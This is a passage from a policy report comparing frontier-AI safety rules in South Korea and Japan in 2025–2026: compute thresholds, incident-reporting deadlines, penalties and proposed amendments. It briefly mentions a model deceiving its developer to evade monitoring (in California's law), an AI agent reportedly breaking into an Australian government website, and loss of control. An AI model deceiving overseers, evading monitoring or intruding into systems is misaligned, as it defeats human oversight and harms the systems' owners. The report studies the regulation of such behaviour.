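Their caution had some merit, since Japan had no settled criterion for choosing which developers to regulate, and waiting let it learn from the first laws abroad. But a new Japanese law takes time. The AI bill went through the Diet in three months, after a year of preparation by the party, the council and the study group. If the government began the same process only after a serious risk became apparent, the models at issue would probably be several generations old by the time the law took effect.

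In their resolutions, both committees described AI as advancing at an accelerating pace and asked for constant review of the Act, the national plan and the guidelines, partly so that the government could respond to new risks in time. This is the closest either resolution comes to addressing how soon much more capable AI might arrive. The request for constant review also goes beyond the Act's own review clause, which requires the government to examine how the law is working in light of international trends and other changes, and to take any measures it finds necessary.

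Neither the clause nor the resolutions give a date. A fixed deadline would have forced ministers to report back by a certain year, whereas they can easily claim to be meeting a duty of constant review, and it is hard to prove that they are not. One Asia Lawyers notes that the government repeated the phrase about constant review in its second AI plan in July 2026.

The Diet also gave itself little role in these later decisions. Under Article 18, the headquarters drafts the national AI plan, the cabinet adopts it and the prime minister publishes it. Neither house votes on the plan or the guidelines. Members would have to ask the government to find out whether it had considered measures against uncooperative developers.

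### Promulgation

On 2 June, five days after the final vote, the AI Strategy Council met for half an hour at the prime minister's office. Kiuchi told its members that the government had based the bill on their February interim report, according to the official summary, 内閣府's *第14回 ＡＩ戦略会議 議事要旨* (2025). Prime Minister Ishiba attended, as did Atsushi Okada, one of the lawyers who had proposed binding duties for frontier developers sixteen months earlier.

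The government promulgated the Act on 4 June. The principles, the duty to cooperate and the articles on guidelines and incidents took effect that day. The provisions on the national plan and the cabinet headquarters took effect on 1 September, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025). That document describes the aim as a legal system that follows international guidelines, combines innovation with a response to risk, and could serve as a model for the world.

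## South Korea, 2025 to 2026: the compute-based safety duty in detail

When the AI Basic Act became law in January 2025, Article 32 did not specify a training-compute threshold. The science ministry had a year to choose one and decide what developers above it would have to do. It published a first set of draft rules on 8 September 2025. A formal draft of the enforcement decree followed on 12 November, with comments due by 22 December, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Enforcement Decree of AI Basic Act Open for Public Comment*. The decree took effect with the Act on 22 January 2026.

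Some members wanted more time, and in April 2025 Hwang Jung-a, a former scientist who had sponsored one of the nineteen merged bills, proposed postponing enforcement of the Act by three years. Park writes that the proposal failed to win support in the science and broadcasting committee, and the ministry publicly denied that it had decided on a delay.

### What Article 32 requires

Article 32(1) applies to any AI system whose cumulative training compute reaches the level set by decree. An AI business operator must identify, assess and mitigate the system's risks over its whole life cycle, and must set up a risk management system that monitors AI-related safety accidents and responds to them. Article 32(2) requires the operator to submit the results to the science minister, and Article 32(3) requires the minister to publish the detailed methods.

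The wording is broad enough to cover catastrophic risk, since a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon is a risk in its life cycle. But the article names no specific dangers, so a developer could write mainly about biased answers and privacy leaks and still appear to have complied. The developer also assesses its own system, and the article doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

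It is unclear when the duty begins. A model with one trillion parameters reaches the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after training on about 16.7 trillion tokens. If its developer plans to use 17 trillion, the model is formally below the threshold for the first 98% of the run. The EU's AI Act addresses this by requiring a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach the European threshold.

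It is also unclear who counts as an operator. The Act defines a developer as someone who develops *and provides* AI. At a seminar in November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won pointed out that a bank that builds its own AI to assess loans could argue that it provides loans, not AI (김, 2026, *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). Kang was discussing high-impact AI, but the definition also applies to Article 32. A frontier company normally sells some of its models, which makes it an operator. A laboratory that trained a very capable system and used it only for its own research might not be one, although loss of control could happen there as easily as in a commercial service.

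### From the draft decree to three conditions

The ministry proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in September 2025 and kept it, but changed the status of the other conditions. In the September draft, a system had to reach the threshold and also meet criteria that the minister would announce later, taking into account the state of AI technology and the level of risk. According to CCIA (2025), comments from an American trade association for computer and communications companies, the criteria were in the accompanying guidance. The association asked the ministry to move them into the decree to make them legally binding.

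The draft package was hard to read on this point. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes the duty as covering systems above 10²⁶ FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk". On that reading, the extra criteria would have brought in dangerous models that used less compute. Under Article 24 of the final decree they do the opposite. A system now has to meet all three conditions:

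- its cumulative training compute is at least 10²⁶ FLOP;
- it uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its level of risk could have broad and serious effects on human life, physical safety or basic rights.

The final decree matched CCIA's request on this point, though CCIA's comments may not have been the reason. It did not adopt CCIA's request to apply the test to models instead of systems.

The second and third conditions have a weak basis in the Act. Article 32 allows the decree to set a standard for cumulative compute but doesn't mention the state of the art or the severity of the risk. By adding these conditions, the government narrowed the duty the National Assembly had passed. Someone could argue in court that a decree may not do this, but the companies that the conditions exempt have no reason to sue.

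The third condition is also partly circular, because a developer has to judge a system's risks to find out whether it has a duty to assess them. Almost any frontier model would meet the condition if a plausible possibility of serious harm is enough, but few would if the ministry had to show that a particular model is dangerous. To show that, the ministry would need the evidence that the duty is supposed to produce.

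### Which models reach 10²⁶

The rule of thumb given earlier, compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens, makes the first condition easy to apply when a developer publishes both numbers. For one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶

That is just above the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a sixteenth of the threshold.

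Many recent models have a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of the model's parameters to process each token, so the calculation counts only those parameters. The table applies the rule to two Korean models and one Chinese model, using their developers' published figures.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
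| Example just above the threshold | 1 trillion | 17 trillion | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 102% |
| Example of a mid-sized model | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 6% |
| LG's EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 14 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 3% |
| SK Telecom's A.X K1 | 33 billion of 519 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion of 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 3% |

To reach the threshold, LG would have to use about 37 times the compute it used for EXAONE 4.0. Even if all 519 billion of A.X K1's parameters had been active for every token, its training would have taken about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a third of the threshold.

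Park, writing in early 2026, found that no Korean model reached 10²⁶ and that probably only a few American ones did. Park cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, of 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10²⁶ for OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Epoch AI has to estimate because the leading American companies seldom publish the figures. Models released since then may well have used more compute.

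GPT-4.5 also illustrates the second condition. It came out in February 2025 and, on Epoch's estimate, its training used nearly four times the threshold. By December 2026 it was hard to call it state-of-the-art, so it may no longer be covered, although a model does not become less dangerous when a better one appears. Dropping old models can be reasonable if they were properly assessed, since defenders have had time to adapt and newer models usually pose more risk.

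It is unclear which models the science ministry regards as covered. The ministry would largely depend on developers to tell it how much compute they used, since only they know exactly. Baker Botts reports that the draft guidelines of September 2025 offered three ways to calculate the amount: a theoretical estimate, an empirical or statistical estimate, and hardware logs. The choice of method could matter for a model at 98% of the threshold, though an estimate from parameters and tokens is good enough for one at 3%.

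### Orders, fines and the grace period

According to Venture Square's *The Basic AI Act*, which is written for start-ups, a company that breaches Article 32 can be fined only if it then disobeys an order under Article 40. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won.

The Act is stricter about some smaller failings. The ministry can immediately fine a company for not telling users that a service runs on generative AI. But if a company never checked whether its largest model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, the ministry first orders it to check.

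The maximum fine is tiny compared with the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP. An order might matter more, because a large company's customers and investors would notice it. The ministry might not be able to use an order to take a dangerous model off the market, however. If the violation is a missing risk assessment, the obvious correction is to carry one out, and Article 32 sets no level of risk at which a developer must withdraw a model.

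The ministry has also suspended most enforcement for at least a year from January 2026. During this grace period it will investigate only in serious cases, such as those involving deaths or human rights abuses, according to Park. In *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (정, 2026), a newspaper column, the lawyer Lee Geun-woo reminds companies that the duties still apply while the sanctions are postponed.

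A grace period is reasonable for a labelling rule that thousands of small companies have to learn, but less so for Article 32, which applies to a few of the world's richest AI developers. The exception for deaths also applies only after someone has died, which is too late for a duty meant to find dangers before anyone is hurt.

Most of those developers are foreign. The Act reaches systems outside South Korea that affect users or the market there, as Andrews notes. A foreign operator must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of four tests, which Park lists from the decree:

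- total sales of at least 1 trillion won in the previous year;
- AI-related sales of at least 10 billion won in that year;
- an average of at least 1 million users in South Korea during its last three months;
- an earlier fine under the Act.

The biggest American developers will probably meet at least one of these conditions easily. A newer laboratory that publishes a powerful model for anyone to download may not have the sales or registered users to do so.

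### The draft notice of 2026

Article 32 leaves the practical details to a ministerial notice, which is binding, unlike the ministry's guidelines. The ministry included a first draft in the September 2025 package and had a new one out for comment in summer 2026. The fullest account of the new draft comes from a critic, the Business Software Alliance, a trade body whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft. Its comments of 24 August (BSA, 2026) go through the draft's main articles.

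**What compute counts.** The draft counts all computation related to training, including data preprocessing and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Developers may leave out computation that did not contribute substantially to a real improvement in performance. The broad rule prevents a developer from splitting one long training run into stages and counting only the first. The exception is less clear, because almost every large project includes failed experiments that taught the researchers something. BSA asks the ministry to define what counts as a substantial contribution.

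The developer of a covered system bears the full Article 32 duty, as does any operator whose "substantial modification" brings a system within the rules. The draft does not define "substantial modification".

Suppose that one company trains a model with 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a second company fine-tunes it with another 6 × 10²⁴:

9.5 × 10²⁵ + 0.6 × 10²⁵ = 1.01 × 10²⁶

The first company has no duty because it stayed below the threshold. If the modification is substantial and the model meets the other two conditions, the second company must assess risks over the whole life cycle, including the original training. The second company did about 6% of the computing and may never have seen the training data or the first company's test results. BSA objects that the party that knows least about how the AI was built would have to do all of the documentation.

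Small differences in the count would change the result. If just over 10²⁴ FLOP of the total, about 1%, had gone into work that did not improve the model, the total would be below the threshold and neither company would have a duty. If the first company had used another 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to preprocess its data, it would have reached the threshold by itself.

BSA also worries about companies that routinely fine-tune models. Fine-tuning with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP takes about as much compute as training a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch on 15 trillion tokens. A business that fine-tunes a trillion-parameter model on 100 million tokens of its own documents uses about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times less. That could push a model over the threshold only if it was already just below it. A definition would still help, but few ordinary businesses are likely to inherit the duty by accident.

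BSA proposes limiting the second company's duty to the risks that its own changes create, without automatically making the first company responsible for them. This divides blame fairly, but nobody would then have to assess the dangers already present in the original model, which provides most of the combined system's capabilities. The ministry could instead require the first developer to share its test results when a later change brings its model within Article 32. 김 reports that Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, raised the wider problem at the November seminar, saying that lawmakers need to consider how to divide responsibility when a model is sound on delivery but becomes defective through later training or updates.

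An operator would have to file a first report within 24 hours of learning of an AI-related safety accident. A report on its initial response would be due within 7 days and a final report within 15 days, both counted from the first report. The final report would have to cover the cause, the extent of the damage, the removal of remaining risks and a plan to prevent a recurrence.

This is much faster than the first draft, which gave developers seven days to report a serious incident. The first draft also set deadlines for routine reports: three months after confirmation that a system was covered, one month after a material change or a new risk, and then once a year. It is unclear whether the new draft keeps these deadlines. For catastrophic risk, routine reports may matter more than incident reports because they could reveal a dangerous ability before anyone uses it.

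BSA wants a longer first deadline and no fixed deadline for the final report. It points out that the 24 hours might start when a company first suspects an accident, has good reason to believe one has happened, or has confirmed it. BSA prefers confirmation, which would prevent false alarms but would also let a company delay the report by investigating slowly. A short first notice that the company can correct later seems a better compromise, particularly when an AI agent may still be causing damage. BSA's objection to a fixed deadline for the final report is more persuasive, since 15 days may be too short to find out why a large model behaved as it did.

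BSA objects more strongly to the definitions. The draft defines risk as the possibility of harm to life, physical safety or basic rights, together with the severity of that harm. An accident occurs when an AI failure or similar event makes such a risk real, or when there is serious harm to public safety. The constitution's basic rights include privacy, property and the choice of an occupation, so a wrong answer from a chatbot might qualify as an accident. BSA warns that developers might assess fewer risks so that they have fewer accidents to report. The ministry could counter this by listing dangers that every covered developer must assess.

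BSA mainly asked the ministry to postpone the notice until it had finished reviewing the Act. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that the ministry had adopted a final version of the notice. Covered developers have been legally required to submit results since January, but there is apparently no binding rule on what to submit or when.

### How the rules compare with those abroad

The table compares Article 32 with the EU's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models, the 2023 US executive order on AI, and California's 2025 frontier AI law (SB 53).

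| | South Korea | EU AI Act | US order of 2023 (revoked) | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10²⁶ | More than 10²⁵ | More than 10²⁶; 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²⁶, including fine-tuning |
| Role of other criteria | Two more conditions, both required | Commission can add models below the threshold; developers can contest their inclusion | None | Main duties only for developers with revenue above 500 million dollars |
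| First report of a serious incident | 24 hours (draft) | Without undue delay | No deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Highest fine | 30 million won, after disobeying an order | 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | None in the order | 1 million dollars per violation |

The EU's compute threshold is one-tenth of South Korea's. A model with one trillion parameters would reach it after training on 1.7 trillion tokens instead of 17 trillion. EU developers can challenge the presumption that a model above the threshold poses systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it that has comparable abilities. South Korea's Article 32 doesn't cover any system below 10²⁶ operations, however capable it is.

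The American order's main compute threshold was closer to the one in Article 32, but the order also set a threshold a thousand times lower for biological models, reflecting the idea that a specialised system could be dangerous with much less compute. South Korea applies a single threshold to every kind of AI. The order mostly required developers to tell the government what they were training and how their safety tests had gone, while Article 32 also requires them to reduce the risks they find.

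BSA cites longer foreign deadlines as a reason to relax the Korean ones, but its European example is the rule for high-risk AI systems, not the EU's counterpart to Article 32. That rule generally allows 15 days, with 10 days where someone may have died and 2 days for widespread violations or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The counterpart to Article 32 is the EU's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk. For these models, the EU AI Act requires reports without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. South Korea's draft is still the strictest of these for an ordinary serious incident.

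However, California's law is better suited to loss of control. As BSA's own summary shows, the law's definition of a critical safety incident includes cases where a model deceives its developer to evade control or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. This applies even if nobody is hurt. It is doubtful whether such deception would count as an accident under the Korean draft. BSA wants South Korea to limit the term "accident" to events such as death, serious injury and major property damage, which would clearly exclude such cases.

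A recent case in Australia suggests why governments want early reports. In September 2026, OpenAI told the Australian government that an AI agent had broken into a government website, according to ZDNet Korea's *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로* (2026). The government concluded that it had received too little information, and in November it announced plans for mandatory incident reports and independent assessments. A Korean rule with a 24-hour deadline could bring faster notice of a similar event, if the agent ran on a covered system and the intrusion counted as an accident.

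### Whether compute is a sensible criterion

A compute threshold can include harmless large models and miss dangerous smaller ones. The decree's second and third conditions help only with the first problem, but most of the serious criticism is about the dangerous models that the threshold misses.

CCIA argues, for example, that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 performs about as well as models that South Korea would treat as high-risk, but falls outside the rules merely because it used less compute. Published figures put its training compute at about a thirtieth of South Korea's threshold. It would also fall below the EU's lower threshold, so the EU has the same problem. As training methods improve, a fixed threshold will miss more of the models the rules are meant to cover.

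The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, concludes in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) that the Assembly should remove compute from Article 32. It wants the Korean safety institute to test AI systems after release in high-impact sectors, monitor failures and publish its findings, so that oversight is based on how systems perform in practice.

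This would correct a weakness of the present law, which relies on developers to assess themselves. But testing after release is a poor protection against the worst risks. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can recall every copy, and a single misuse may be enough to cause a disaster. Testing by sector could also miss dangers that fall outside every sector. And an institute with limited staff would need a way to decide which models to examine first, for which it can use compute, since that is known in advance.

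The best defence of the threshold is that it needs to identify developers who should find out how dangerous their models are, not to predict the danger itself. If it covers a harmless model, the developer only has to complete an assessment and a report. CCIA concedes that the requirements are not strict and match what companies already do voluntarily. This defence does not work for dangerous models below the threshold, which need some test of ability.

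Park also points out that a training threshold ignores inference compute, the computation a system uses while working on an answer. Newer systems owe part of their ability to it, so two products based on the same model may differ greatly in what they can do if one can work on a problem for a minute and the other for a week. The draft notice would count fine-tuning and other later training, but not inference compute. A law could hardly add up inference compute in the same way, because the amount depends on how each customer uses the model. Testing covered models with generous amounts of it would be more practical.

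CCIA also argues that a high threshold burdens American companies but leaves out their Korean and Chinese competitors, which may conflict with South Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under its free trade agreement with the United States. The threshold does have this uneven effect, but it applies to any company that trains a model of that size. If unequal treatment were the main concern, a lower threshold would reduce it by covering more Korean and Chinese models. CCIA instead asked the ministry to abolish the threshold or, failing that, to limit it to base models, exclude fine-tuned versions and review the figure regularly.

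The request about base models is reasonable. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, and this definition fits a finished product at least as well as the model inside it. BSA notes that hundreds of systems, from translation tools to chatbots, can use one language model. If each system counted separately, companies would repeat much the same assessment for each one. Applying the duty to the model would avoid this, although some dangers appear only when a developer connects a model to tools that let it act.

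In November 2025, civil society groups called the regulation in the draft decree "virtually non-existent", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash* (2025). Critics also said that the definition of the AI subject to safety duties was far too narrow. The three conditions support these complaints, because few models anywhere meet the first, models stop meeting the second as they age, and the third gives their developers another ground for claiming exemption.

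Park considers the ministry's safety guideline rigorous but finds its obligations broad and ambiguous. A frontier rule should apply to few companies, so the small number of covered models is not a fault in itself. But a developer can avoid the duty by failing to meet any one condition, and the ministry has no power to extend the duty to a model it has reason to think is dangerous. Removing the second and third conditions would require only a new decree. Covering models that fall below the compute threshold but have dangerous abilities would probably require an amendment to the Act, because Article 32 refers only to compute.

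### Proposals to change the Act

In March 2026, soon after the Act took effect, the ministry launched a group of academics, industry associations and civil society organisations to review it. BSA, which takes part, expected the group to examine whether cumulative compute was still a suitable criterion, whether the duty should apply to models or systems, and who should bear it. There is no public record of the group's conclusions on Article 32. Judging by a ZDNet Korea headline, the government was still promising on 16 November to revise the Act to support business innovation.

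The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy, of which Park is a member, had already told the ministry what to amend. Its list, as Park reproduces it, covers the people the law protects, the division of duties between developers and other companies, and the transparency rules, but not the compute threshold. The council also wanted the ministry's rules to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. That would spare their developers from duties that depend on how customers use a model, but it would leave Article 32, which applies only to the very largest models, as practically their only safety duty.

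Other changes in 2026 were about promoting the AI industry. A draft amendment to the decree in May mainly covered public purchasing, help with the cost of AI services, start-up funding and research institutes, according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026). Companies were mostly asking about articles other than Article 32. 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that 212 of the 461 online enquiries the Act's support desk had received by late September concerned transparency duties such as labelling. This is unsurprising, because labelling affects thousands of companies and Article 32 only a few.

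Members of the Assembly were more active, introducing nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party proposed that companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do and manage the risks of connecting it to outside systems. The proposal would address a danger that Article 32 covers only above the compute threshold.

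A bill that Kim Sung-won of the People Power Party introduced with nine other members on 3 August went further. It would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Two years earlier, Kim had sponsored a bill based on the principle of "permit first, regulate later", with no clause on frontier models. The stated reason for the new bill is that powerful models have made such threats real, while existing law has only general provisions on high-impact AI and no adequate safety regime for high-risk models. As 안 summarises it, that reasoning omits Article 32, which had been in force for six months.

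## Japan, June 2025 to December 2026: applying a law without penalties

MLex's *Japan launches debate on AI Basic Plan under new AI Act* reports that the AI Strategic Headquarters, which consists of the whole cabinet, first met on 12 September 2025 under Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba. Officials then tried to work with the law as the Diet had passed it, but some companies declined to help them. By November 2026 the government was preparing to amend the Act to add safety duties and penalties for providers of advanced AI.

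### The headquarters, the guidelines and the first plan

A council of ministries coordinates the headquarters' work, and a panel of outside experts advises it. At the first meeting, officials aimed to finish the national AI plan and the guidelines required by Article 13 by the end of the year, according to the Cabinet Office's *今後の検討事項について* (2025), and they finished both on time.

The headquarters adopted the guidelines on 19 December 2025, after Sanae Takaichi had succeeded Ishiba. Officials had earlier circulated an outline, *ＡＩ法に基づく指針骨子（案）の概要*, with ten principles ranging from safety and security to fair competition and innovation. It addresses three groups: research institutes and businesses, national and local government, and citizens. Businesses are to ensure "sufficient safety", be transparent and govern their AI as a whole. The outline has no separate part for frontier developers,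 so it groups a bank that buys a chatbot with the company that trained the underlying model. Unless the final text is structured differently, officials can cite little in the guidelines when they want a developer to test for dangerous abilities.

The cabinet adopted the first plan four days later. The Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025) divides risks into technical ones such as wrong answers, social ones such as discrimination and crime, and risks to national security, for which cyberattacks are the only example. It does not mention biological or chemical weapons or loss of control, although the government's advisers had named these risks in February. It also has no category for frontier models. The plan mostly addresses ministries and names those responsible for each measure, while companies appear as recipients of subsidies and encouragement.

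Even so, the plan commits the government to a much stronger safety institute and to reviewing the plan, in principle every year. On the day the headquarters adopted the guidelines, Takaichi asked the AI minister, Kimi Onoda, to expand the plan by the following summer with investment targets, institutional reform, training and a data strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *人工知能基本計画の改定に向けて* (2026). Her list did not include safety, though officials later added the safety institute to the agenda.

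### What officials did with Article 16

Officials first used Article 16 for two surveys. They began both before the headquarters existed, and the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ法に基づく調査研究等について* summarised them in September 2025.

The first survey covered AI that makes sexual deepfakes, including child pornography. Officials looked at which apps could produce such images, how the images spread and how many people they had harmed. The officials found that the images had become easy to make, and expected the problem to grow because a non-profit organisation was hearing of more victims. The second survey covered AI in hiring, pay and staff assessment. Companies in Japan already sold such systems, but only some employers used them. In both cases officials promised to keep monitoring the issue and to consider measures with other ministries. The summary reports no advice to a named company.

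A harder test came in January 2026, when people around the world were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, to make sexualised images of others without their consent. The Japanese government sent written questions to X, the social network where Grok operates, asking how it protected people's privacy and their rights over their own image, according to Invezz's *X faces fresh Japan scrutiny as Grok deepfake concerns spread worldwide* (2026). On 16 January the government threatened "all possible measures" against the company. *Japan rebukes X over Grok sexual deepfake images, promises action* (Kwaak, 2026) called this the government's sternest warning yet, which implies that milder ones had not been enough.

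It is unclear whether the questions formally invoked Article 16, how X answered, or whether Japan took any further step. The case fits the article well, since the harm had already occurred. But Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines had by then restricted access to Grok. The AI Promotion Act gave Japan no power to do the same, so any real threat had to rest on another law.

The third piece of evidence is the most important but the least detailed. In November 2026 a government working group wrote that the state had carried out studies under Article 16 and that some businesses had not cooperated. The news site 日本時事新聞 points out in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) that the group did not name the businesses or the studies. The refusals could therefore have concerned deepfakes, hiring software or the safety tests of a frontier model.

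One of the identified cases concerned software for employers and the others concerned harmful images. None was about dangerous capabilities. In September 2025 officials listed AI developers' safety measures among the subjects for later studies. Such a study could have tested whether AI systems would help with weapons or cyberattacks, but if officials carried one out, its results are not among the known cases.

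### Frontier AI enters the plan

The government's language changed considerably in the first half of 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026), dated 14 July, repeatedly refers to "highly capable frontier AI", mainly because of the spread of agents, AI systems that plan a task, carry it out and correct their own mistakes. The plan describes attacks in which an agent finds weaknesses in a computer system, works out a way in and revises its approach as it goes. It also warns of large-scale failures caused by chains of malfunctions and directs the police and other bodies to prepare for AI-assisted terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons.

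The plan still mostly omits loss of control. A chain of malfunctions among systems is an accident, and the plan does not cover a model that works against its operators. It does call for control functions in the design of models and for technical controls such as guardrails.

Much of the plan's discussion of frontier AI concerns its use in cyber defence. Ministries are to use frontier models to search government systems for weaknesses, and are to cooperate more closely with the companies that develop them. This is sensible, because defenders are at a disadvantage if attackers have newer models. But the government therefore needs help from foreign developers whose safety it would like to examine, which may make it reluctant to press them.

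Under the plan, officials should use Article 16 of the Act in "a more agile manner" and keep reviewing the system, including the Act itself, because of risks such as those from frontier AI. Thirteen months after the Act's promulgation, the cabinet had thus opened the way to amending it, while repeating the ambition to make Japan the world's most AI-friendly country.

The Japan Association of New Economy (2026) complained that the public had less than a week to comment on the draft plan, and that the government had handled the Article 13 guidelines in much the same way. Such short consultations were a poor way to win companies' voluntary cooperation, which the system depends on.

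The governing party was also looking for a new approach. In May a Liberal Democratic Party subcommittee's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) had called for three changes of outlook, including a shift from arguing over how strict regulation should be to "designing trust". In October Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, similarly told experts that a flat debate between tighter and looser rules could no longer deal with the problem.

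### From a review to a draft bill in one month

On 28 October 2026, Shiozaki opened the first meeting of a working group on the legal system for AI. Its seven members included Naoto Ikegai, Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, three of the five experts who had proposed binding duties for frontier developers in February 2024. George Shishido of the University of Tokyo chaired the group, and the other three members were another academic, the head of an AI company and a representative of the business federation Keidanren.

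The minutes do not name speakers, but 日本時事新聞 summarises their views in *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). One member said that Article 16 worked only in some respects, and that it might be time to require some disclosure by law. Another asked whether officials could demand a report when an infringement was only likely. Someone also noted that industry-specific laws apply close to the point of use, which leaves model development and testing without rules. On the other side, members warned against treating every risk as a matter for AI law, and said that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether a rule covered them.

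Takaichi publicly committed the government to a review on 9 November, at a French-organised conference on AI security. Two days later, officials showed the working group a first draft of the duties, and six companies gave their views. The group circulated a fuller outline on 18 November. The table compares the outline with the present Act and with South Korea's Article 32.

| | Japan's Act of 2025 | Outline of 18 November 2026 | South Korea's Article 32 |
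|---|---|---|---|
| AI covered | All AI | AI able to play a central part in serious harm, if used to some extent in Japan; no figure yet | At least 10²⁶ FLOP, plus two further conditions |
| Safety duty | None | Take measures to keep AI safe from the risks covered | Identify, assess and reduce risks |
| Serious incidents | No duty to report | Duty to report to the state | Duty to respond; 24-hour first report in the draft notice |
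| Official requests for information | Duty to cooperate, without a sanction | Duty to answer, backed by a penalty | Ministry can investigate suspected breaches |
| Penalty | None | For breaching reporting duties or orders; amount open | Up to 30 million won, for disobeying an order |

The risks covered are cyberattacks, terrorism with the weapons listed in the second plan, and unexpected behaviour by AI that causes serious disorder. The last includes loss of control, which the 2025 interim report had listed as a risk that no law covered. The Chinese technology site IT之家, relaying the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *日本拟修改人工智能法：要求企业防范AI失控* (2026), also describes loss of control as one of the threats behind the amendment.

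A provider could be punished only for refusing to report or to follow an official instruction, not for neglecting safety itself. The outline is inconsistent about which instructions count, since one passage attaches penalties to orders and another to recommendations. South Korea's Act works in a similar way, except that a Japanese company could also be penalised simply for withholding information, which was the problem officials had encountered.

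On 27 November the working group presented the outline of a bill. Jiji Press's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reported that the bill would oblige providers of advanced AI services to prevent cyberattacks, apparently with OpenAI and Anthropic in mind, and that the government wanted to submit it to the Diet early. As of early December the 2025 Act still applied unchanged. These events all took place within the government, and the accounts of the working group don't show what Diet members asked ministers during 2026. Those questions are recorded in the Diet's minutes.

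Several gaps remain in the outline. It applies to companies that provide AI services, so purely internal use of a dangerous model might escape it, as in South Korea. In the earlier draft, officials said they still had to decide how to treat research and development. The test of use in Japan also fits cyberattacks poorly, since a criminal abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that hardly anyone in Japan uses. The group has yet to define the level of ability that brings a model under the law. Members doubted that compute alone would be enough, because the amount needed for a given ability keeps falling, and one suggested measuring abilities as well. That would catch efficient models that South Korea's threshold misses, but someone would have to test a model to find out whether the law covers it.

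### Keeping the Act or binding developers

Even the working group wanted to keep most of the Act. It said it would be inappropriate to regulate AI development and use in themselves, and it would leave most risks to existing laws and guidelines. The dispute is about whether to add a narrow set of duties.

The best argument against such a rule is that Japan still has its original problem of lagging in AI. According to the second plan, its gap with faster-growing countries in AI use and private investment widened in 2025. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) reports that only 8.9% of organisations in health care, nursing care and welfare had adopted generative AI. But a rule limited to a few developers would not stop a nursing home from buying software, and the outline would mostly spare companies that build products on someone else's model.

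Google, which appeared before the group on 11 November, warned against a rigid approach and against duties that apply before release. It wanted any duty to report incidents limited to cases that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Such a duty would be easy to understand and cost companies little, but the government would learn about a dangerous model only after the damage. Google also asked that safety standards apply regardless of a company's size or nationality or whether it publishes its model weights, a request that is easier to support.

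SB Intuitions, a Japanese AI developer, warned that if Japan cannot make foreign companies obey a law, only domestic ones will bear the burden. This is a serious objection to a badly enforced law, but a weaker argument for the present law, which has the same imbalance.

Anthropic's Japanese arm took the opposite position from Google, telling the group that developers' voluntary efforts were not enough. It supported clear rules and government oversight, including incident reports and a risk report every six months, but only for the most advanced models. Anthropic has an interest here too. It must already follow similar rules elsewhere, and it asked for a system in which one evaluation and one report would satisfy several countries. That does not make the proposal wrong, and companies rarely ask for duties that would bind them.

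The case for binding duties, like the February 2024 draft, is based mainly on the government's need for information, and it does not require believing that a catastrophe is near. In its November outline, the working group called it indispensable for the state to be able to collect information quickly when serious harm has occurred or is likely.

Safety duties would not settle who is responsible when an AI agent signs a contract, for instance by placing an order over budget. A separate panel began work on that question on 24 November, according to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026).

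### Did companies cooperate without penalties?

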